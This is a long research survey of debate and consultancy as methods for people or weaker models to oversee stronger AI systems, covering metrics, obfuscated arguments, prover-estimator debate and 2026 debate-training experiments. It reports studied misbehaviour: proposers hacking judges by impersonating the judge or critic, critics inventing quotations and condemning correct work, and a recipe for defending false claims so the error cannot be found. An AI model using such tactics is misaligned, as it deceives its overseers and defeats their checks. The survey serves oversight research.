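Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should replace the assigned baseline with the open one. In Roger's version, the consultant picks an answer and justifies it, and is trained with a reward that depends on how convinced the judge is. After training, the developer uses the answer the consultant picks. If correct answers are easier to argue for, this training should push even a deceptive model to choose them.

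Roger also described situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly random, but the judge finds correct answers slightly more convincing on average. A debate depends on one noisy verdict, so it is right little more than half the time. A consultant trained on many verdicts can learn which kind of answer the judge finds more convincing on average and always choose the correct one. A consultant can also work through a long calculation before committing to an answer. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to do this, because half the time the calculation will support its opponent.

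Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY. Kenton's and Elasky's teams used open consultants without such training, so their results do not test this prediction.

In replies to Roger's post, a researcher who had used the assigned design defended it as a way to compare protocols. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, which leaves little room to detect a difference between protocols. The researcher also thought a trained open consultant should be compared with a trained debater that chooses its own answer.

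Another reply questioned whether correct answers are more convincing when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, but would have to choose between them in a debate. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, training an open consultant teaches it to give that answer. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable models, but said only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

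Assigned consultancy, in which a model must defend a randomly chosen answer, is a reasonable baseline for studying what an opponent contributes. Developers would not normally use a model this way, so it is a poor baseline for deciding whether to use debate.

### Giving consultancy the same resources

Debate might also beat consultancy because two models do more work than one. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran two consultants on each programming problem. Each wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge marked both. With the larger Qwen pairing, adding the second consultant raised the score from 0.695 to 0.717, which was not significant (p = 0.24). With the smaller pairing, it lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). The extra work therefore does not seem to explain debate's gain on these problems. The team did not run this control on the puzzles.

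The control can also mislead if it replaces the original baseline. On the smaller pairing, debate was no better than one consultant, but two consultants did 5.6 points worse than one. A team that compared debate only with two consultants might have reported an advantage of about 5 points.

A second consultant helped much more in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where the two consultants defended opposite answers. Elasky's consultants each defended their own solution, so the judge still heard no criticism of either. The tasks also differed, but the contrast suggests that a second model helps mainly by giving the judge a reason to doubt the first.

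Research on multi-agent discussion, where models revise their answers after reading one another's, shows how much controlling for extra computation can matter. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models that talked for three rounds beat a single model by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on a test of common sense. But a majority vote among nine independent answers, the same number of responses, did about as well on the first two tests and 2.3 points better on the third. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports that discussion only slightly beat voting on average. To explain this, Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which discussion leaves the agents' expected average accuracy unchanged from round to round. Discussion sometimes keeps an advantage, though. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested models on inferring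 unstated product attributes, discussion scored 87.9% and a vote with the same number of model calls scored 86.7%.

### Simply trusting the model

People working with a model can outperform it without judging any of its arguments. Bowman and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On the MMLU exam questions, people sent the model fewer messages when they got the answer right (an average of 4.5, versus 5.6 when they got it wrong), and they were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests they answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model.

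For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 65%. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person defers to the model whenever they are unsure, together they score 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%, better than either alone. But if the model improves to 98%, the person adds less than 1 point to the model's score.

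The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people may also send more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people had no time to read the whole story and so could rarely rely on their own knowledge. Deferring when unsure therefore probably explains only part of the original gain.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, subjects that few people know well. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, chosen so that GPT-3.5 alone got exactly three right. Everyone answered once without help, then questioned the model and answered again. Before questioning it, half also read a one-turn debate with one argument for each answer.

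| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, before any help | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read a one-turn debate and questioned the model | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

People who read the debates did 18 points better than people without help, 4 points better than people who only questioned the model, and 2 points worse than the model. Only the 18-point difference is clearly more than chance. A direct comparison of people who did and did not read a debate found no significant difference in how much their accuracy improved. Those who did not read one scored significantly below the model (p = 0.003), while the gap for those who did was not significant (p = 0.37), but this does not establish that the debates helped.

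According to a longer 2025 version of the paper, the debates did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only a quarter of the questions.

More time did not help people beat the model either. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also had research suggestions from GPT-4, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong.

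Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. They recommend considering open consultancy as a baseline and checking whether a protocol does better than trusting the model.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

The result of the preliminary experiment also depends on the metric. People who read the debates were slightly more accurate, but had a worse Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities they gave (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better).

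Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare consultancy with other protocols. A judge who believed everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet said, for example, would have been over 90% accurate on GSM8K problems where the model chose its own answer.

They propose a different measure, the agent score difference, which is how much more a model gains by defending the correct answer than by defending the wrong one:

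agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model has defended it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has defended that one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29 (natural logarithms). The two probabilities can sum to more than one because they come from separate conversations.

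Two invented judges in assigned consultancy show how far this measure can depart from accuracy:

| | p₁ | p₂ | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.29 |
| Cautious judge | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100% | 0.20 |

The credulous judge always sides with the consultant and is right half the time, while the cautious judge always narrowly favours the correct answer. Yet the credulous judge gives the consultant a larger reward for being honest rather than dishonest. A judge who believes everything completely would assign probability 1 to the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the consultant would gain nothing from honesty.

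This conflict does not arise in simultaneous debate between copies of a model, because p₁ and p₂ come from the same transcript and add up to one. The agent score difference then depends only on the judge's probability for the correct answer. This metric also allows a fair comparison with direct answering, where a model would be rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believed.

The team tried the measure on 100 GSM8K questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version based on squared errors instead of logarithms, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, direct answering 1.24 and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. If the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to one, it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% when answering directly and 84% to 86% after debate. Debate's advantage was therefore very large over consultancy but modest over direct answering.

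A single argument for one answer, with no questions from the judge, scored 1.23, far better than consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that asking questions had made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also used different prompts. They told the consultant that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct, while for the single argument they used the debaters' prompt, telling the model to expect an opponent. The wording could account for some of the gap.

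They also report that more persuasive debaters gained more from honesty, although their 2024 test on GSM8K found no link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. The new test used different models, gave some debaters a calculator and measured persuasiveness differently. In debate, the new persuasiveness measure and the agent score difference both depend on the judge's probability for the correct answer, so some of the link may come from how they are calculated.

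### What macro-F1 rewards

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because the share of correct solutions varied between tasks. Another reason was that consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, which raises accuracy when most solutions are correct.

But macro-F1 also depends on how often a judge says "correct", even if the judge is guessing. If 50 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90 at random will, on average, approve 45 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, and reject 5 of each. The F1 score for "correct" is then 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 45 + 5) = 0.64, and the score for "incorrect" is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 5 + 45) = 0.17.

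| Share approved at random | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 50% |

If judges approved 90% of solutions after consultancy and 50% after debate, debate would appear to have a 10-point advantage even if every verdict were a guess.

This effect is much smaller in Elasky's results. With the larger Qwen pairing on programming problems, the judge approved 86% of solutions after consultancy and 79% after debate. Random verdicts at those rates would differ by about 1 point of macro-F1, while the team measured a difference of 14.0 points.

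The size of the gain still depends on the metric. In plain accuracy, debate's advantage on this pairing was 7.6 points. On each of the two puzzle pairings it was about 11 points, compared with 14.0 and 15.7 in macro-F1. All three gains remain significant, but they are smaller in accuracy because debate helped mostly on wrong solutions. These were the minority, so each one counts for more in macro-F1.

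## Unequal skill and effort between honest and dishonest debaters

A judge may pick the right answer because debate exposes lies, or because the debater defending the wrong answer was bad at lying. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations, and in the second case the result may not carry over to models that lie more willingly or more skilfully. An honest debater can also lose even when it knows the answer, because some false arguments take far more work to refute than to make.

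### When the dishonest side argues badly

Michael and colleagues said that their dishonest human debaters might have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, which would have raised the judges' accuracy. They could not settle this from the transcripts, because that would require inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

Their error analysis does not help much in comparing the two sides' skill either, because it covered only the debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of those, the honest debater failed to make good use of the evidence. A dishonest debater's missed chances would mostly be in the debates that judges got right.

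The consultancy results show how much skill at lying can matter. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a correct one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggested that judges can spot a consultant who lies clumsily but may never stop doubting one who is honest.

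Their advice to judges exploited this weakness. It recommended asking an AI debater to summarize the whole story, because its training might lead a model defending a wrong answer to reveal the right one. It also listed missing or irrelevant quotations as signs of dishonesty. These methods would work less well on a model that had learned to avoid such mistakes.

### What a better liar does to accuracy

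Khan and colleagues calculated separate Elo ratings for defending correct and wrong answers, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of better lying. If the honest side leads by 100 points, the judge is right 64% of the time. If a new version of the debater is 100 points better at defending wrong answers but no better at defending correct ones, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, even with the same judge and questions.

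The next table shows the same calculation for the main scores reported by Khan and colleagues. Each 100 points the dishonest side gains divides the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.8.

| Judge | Accuracy now | Honest side's lead | Accuracy if the dishonest side gains 100 points | Accuracy if it gains 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 64% | 100 | 50% | 36% |
| Khan's model judges | 76% | 200 | 64% | 50% |
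| Khan's human judges | 88% | 346 | 80% | 70% |

If the dishonest side gained 200 points, debate's advantage over direct answering would shrink from 28 points to 2 for the model judges and 10 for the human judges. These are projections, and real judges might do better, since even a very skilful liar may struggle to explain away a verified quotation that settles the question.

A gain of this size is plausible. In the self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, training added an estimated 250 points to the debater's rating when arguing for wrong answers. The honest side gained slightly more, so accuracy rose. A gain on the dishonest side alone would be dangerous, and it could happen if a model that already argues well for the truth loses its reluctance to lie.

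Using only debaters trained to be helpful and honest could hide this danger. Michael and colleagues warned that strong dishonest strategies might then appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to counter them. Some of the training experiments in the next section therefore prompt debaters to mislead the judge.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater who defends a wrong answer is not lying if it believes the answer. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues measured what the models believed before the debates. They asked each of the four models 300 questions, five times each, and treated its most common answer to each as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model became inconsistent, leaving 145 for the debates.

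In simultaneous debates, each of the four models defended both sides of every question. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it, and the gap was especially large for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

But the models may have won because the positions they believed in were easier to defend. One question was whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam, and another was whether a personal trainer should claim false certifications. The models tended to give the conventional answers, and the judge probably agreed with them. The judge usually picked the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it, so a model defending cheating could lose whatever it believed.

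A separate comparison also suggests the models did not argue badly against their beliefs. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often tell more elaborate stories, but are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

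The study is therefore weak evidence that sincerity itself makes a debater more persuasive. A better test would use questions on which two models disagree, so that each position has one debater who believes it and one who does not. Even then, questions with no correct answer could not show how sincerity affects a judge's accuracy.

### Arguments that are easier to make than to refute

In debates about stories, lying often takes more effort than telling the truth. Michael and colleagues showed the judge both speeches at the same time partly because dishonest debaters tended to take longer, which could have given them away. In other debates, the honest side has more to do. If each side has 150 words, a dishonest debater could make five false claims of 30 words each. An opponent who needs 60 words to refute each claim could answer only two.

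In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that giving debaters more words would not solve. They ran debates between people on physics questions, with judges who knew less physics, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a small number of errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows where the errors are.

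One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a smaller number X and claim both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would need information about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument. They were more worried about their physics debates, where false arguments looked much like honest ones.

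They also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and then argue for two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the error is in the first line, and if A is true, it is in the second. An opponent who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which line is wrong. The debater can defend each line in the same way, which doubles the number of claims each round but leaves only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one.

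The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all are right is only 74%, so a judge has good reason to be suspicious of honest arguments too.

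It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Obfuscation was less clearly useful in ordinary free-text debates, because dishonest debaters could also be vague or change the subject. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem, but their result is weak evidence about long technical arguments because their debates were about short stories, where a debater can often point to a decisive passage.

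If obfuscation is common, the 2018 proposal was too optimistic about what debate can check. Its mathematical analogy assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. In the analogy, this reduces the class of problems debate can check from PSPACE to MA, which is similar to NP except that the checker can also use random numbers.

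Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every step for the judge, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system may have far too many steps to write out in a form people can judge.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the error. It works as follows:

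1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the argument for its answer into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

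The final claim is worth

prover's reward = direction × (verdict − estimate)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims that a person can judge. One is false, but neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, the prover gains nothing from obfuscation, even though the estimator never finds the false subclaim.

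Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest prover can earn at least a fixed average reward against any estimator. They also proved that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right on 60% of questions would earn at most about 60% of that fixed amount, so training should favour correct answers.

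The two main assumptions behind the guarantee for honest provers are that the prover can answer every subclaim that might come up and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

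For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, a single error is enough, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for the drug claim and 1,000 for the proof, ignoring constant factors.

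When the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even if they are correct. This protects against dishonest provers but could rule out many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check mathematical steps and debate to evaluate claims based on uncertain evidence.

The proof's bound on the estimator's computing effort includes the term 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only when q is small. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find it. The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular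 one.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition. The paper reports no experiments with language models, so whether real debaters can learn these strategies is an open question.

### When a judge can check only a few claims

A small experiment in 2026 found that letting the judge check some facts could hurt the honest side. Two copies of a language model debated questions about invented worlds, using descriptions that the judge could not read. The judge could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions, and that model checked claims against the description. The experiment used two judges, one the same model as the debaters and the other much smaller.

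Both judges sided with the dishonest debater more often when they could check a few claims than when they could check none. In a smaller test with many more checks, the larger judge made no mistakes. Some errors arose because the fact-checker rejected a claim by the honest debater that was essentially true but included a detail missing from the description. A more careful fact-checker might prevent these errors. In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its argument. The smaller judge made this mistake especially often. It resembles the problem with obfuscated arguments, where almost every claim a judge checks turns out to be true.

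The larger judge was almost always right without fact-checking, although it had no prior information about the invented worlds. The dishonest debater may have been unconvincing, in which case a more convincing one could change the results both with and without fact-checking.

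## Training models on debate, with conflicting outcomes

Irving and colleagues had proposed using debate to train models. Four studies in 2026 tried this or simulated it, and their conclusions differ. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic made the proposer more accurate and kept the judge reliable for longer. In a smaller experiment with Qwen models, the proposer also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by sampling and found that adding a critic usually helped, while improving the critic made no detectable difference. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate, and the prover barely learned.

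Earlier training experiments on QuALITY assigned the answers and measured the judge's accuracy. Three of these four studies instead let a model propose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics (MATH) | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs | QuALITY |
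| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama, 1B to 8B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N, no training | Reinforcement learning for the prover, supervised learning for the estimator |
| Main measures | Proposer's accuracy, judge's reliability | Same | Accuracy of the selected answer | Estimator's calibration, prover's reward |
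| Result | Both better than without a critic | Accuracy rose, reliability fell | Critic helped, optimizing it did not | Little learning |

### A critic with a word limit

In the DeepMind experiment, one model played both proposer and critic. The proposer solved a problem, and the critic assessed the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, after unlimited private reasoning. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve about 67% of the validation problems alone. This was slightly more than the debating model could solve before training, but the debating model soon overtook it.

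Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the same training without a critic, and with training on the true answers. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge. This percentage is very uncertain. The published intervals imply a gain from debate of roughly 0.7 to 3.5 points, which is between about 17% and 79% of the gap. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. It also rests on three runs without a critic, four debate runs with varying word limits and prompts, and a single run with true answers.

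After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off near its peak with one. This difference matters more in practice because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is safer than one they must stop at the right moment.

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

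MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. Suppose the proposer then learns to fool the judge, which now accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls only from 90% to 79%, but its MCC falls to 0.34.

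Without a critic, the proposer learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It wrote remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon, and counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. It added comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic), and the judge accepted the answer. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may have typed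 letter 9 before lunch, or the letter may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

Slower training could explain part of debate's advantage. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had less chance to discover tricks. However, the debaters seem to have stopped improving. When the team matched proposers and critics from nearby points in one run, neither showed consistent progress after about 40% of training. Running the baseline for longer at the lower learning rate would directly test whether slower training contributed.

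### A weaker judge and dishonest prompts

To see whether more debate could compensate for a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge stayed most reliable, and the proposer was most accurate, when the proposer could rebut the critic. Both did worse with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With a rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal had given no advantage.

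The debates were less encouraging. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capital letters and accused the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer exchanges.

In another test, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes revealing this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Debate was not necessary for this, since the same thing happened without a critic. However, debate again kept the judge more reliable.

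Telling the critic to mislead the weakened judge had a more lasting effect. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge became less reliable. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction to deceive.

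### When the critic fools the judge

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the paper. They now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

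A critic that always wins also makes the reward uninformative. If the judge rejects all of the proposer's attempts at a problem by eight votes to none, correct and wrong attempts get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the correct ones. A word limit mostly prevents this. With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

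The critic learned the same behaviour whether or not its prompt asked for honesty. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. By late in training, the critic rarely conceded under either prompt, because its reward depended only on the proposer losing.

The Qwen experiment had no comparable word limit. One version ended after the critique, and another added a rebuttal and a final response from the critic. In the longer version, the weaker judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. It sometimes called a solution correct in its first response, then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became harsher, but more slowly.

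The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With the weaker judge, debate ranked between training without a critic and training on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods did not clearly differ. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts, so the ranking is tentative.

### Was the task too easy?

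Kenton and colleagues suggest two connected reasons why their results differ from those of the Qwen experiment. The Qwen debaters could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions before training. The Qwen researchers then limited each response to 768 tokens, which Kenton's team thinks made the debaters artificially weak. The DeepMind debaters worked on harder problems and still had a lot to learn about solving them and criticizing solutions.

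An easy task probably encourages bad critiques, but it is not their only cause. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of debates, and can win more only by getting correct work rejected. But even when the proposer is right about 75% of the time, as DeepMind's was, most of the critic's possible wins come from attacking correct work.

The DeepMind team's preliminary runs are the best evidence that the task doesn't fully explain the conflicting outcomes. Their problems were hard and their debaters could reason at length, but the critic still hacked the judge when there were no word limits. The Qwen critic's 768 tokens allowed more than 500 words, over three times the largest DeepMind limit. The critic also spoke last in the version with the clearest hacking, and the weaker judge in the Qwen experiment was much less capable than the debaters.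 Any of these differences could have contributed.

The token limit may also explain why accuracy rose. A model that often runs out of space can improve by learning to write shorter solutions, even if the judge's verdicts contain little information about mathematics. The choice of model and dataset raises a similar doubt. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards raised its accuracy on a set of MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. One suggested reason is that the model had seen the problems before. It could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of each problem, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

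*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found large gains from random rewards with that model, but only marginal gains with a version already trained to follow instructions. The Qwen experiment used a later instruction-trained model, so the effect may have been small there. The effect also wouldn't explain why debate did better than training without a critic, since both used the same model and problems. A run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement required a judge.

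Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training the same debaters with the same judge on easy and hard problems, each with and without a 150-word limit on critiques. If the easy task was the main cause, the judge should become unreliable on easy problems even with the word limit. The judge should stay reliable on both kinds of problem when critiques are limited if long critiques were the main cause. Repeating the easy condition with a higher token limit for the proposer's reasoning would test the effect of that limit. A Qwen run of 100 steps cost about $250, so the four main conditions with three seeds each would cost around $3,000, or more on problems that need longer solutions.

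### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to vary the proposer and critic separately. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, each problem took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. The judge used the debate to estimate the probability that each solution was correct.

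The team then calculated what would happen if each side chose the best of n samples. If N answers are ranked from worst to best, the chance of selecting the answer with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random choice. The critic's choice is calculated before the proposer's, so a solution that scores 0.9 after an ordinary critique but 0.2 after the most damaging one would lose to a solution that scores 0.6 after both.

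The main tests covered 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that software can check). With no critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the judge increasingly preferred wrong solutions. Adding a critic generally helped, and adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. Using the extra tokens for the proposer's reasoning instead worked better than debate on Lean and worse on the other two tasks.

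Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on average, but did not conclude that training a critic is useless. The result is imprecise because the programming test had only ten problems and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger. On five of those problems, a better critic helped, usually by finding an input on which the program failed.

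In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques produced a large gain, while choosing the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's scores, which would explain the pattern.

An incorrect critique can also lower the judge's confidence in a program. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly confirmed that figure, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique put the answer at 4, and the chance fell to zero. Both figures were wrong, as the right answer is 5. It takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other.

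Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the proposer and critic had to train together, after preliminary experiments in which debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. The results may be compatible, because best-of-N cannot teach a proposer to use one trick on every problem. Reinforcement learning can, and the DeepMind proposer learned to impersonate the judge this way. An untrained critic might be good enough until the proposer learns such tricks.

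The DeepMind data suggest that these tricks generalize easily to new problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer hacked the judge sooner. Training on true answers generalized less well than training to convince the judge, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems while each problem needs its own mathematics. Training one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, with all else equal, would show when the critic's training starts to matter.

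### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou tested the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which a prover divides a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. They used questions from QuALITY and started both roles from Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models checked the final subclaims, so the supervisor was stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for supervisors that are weaker than the debaters.

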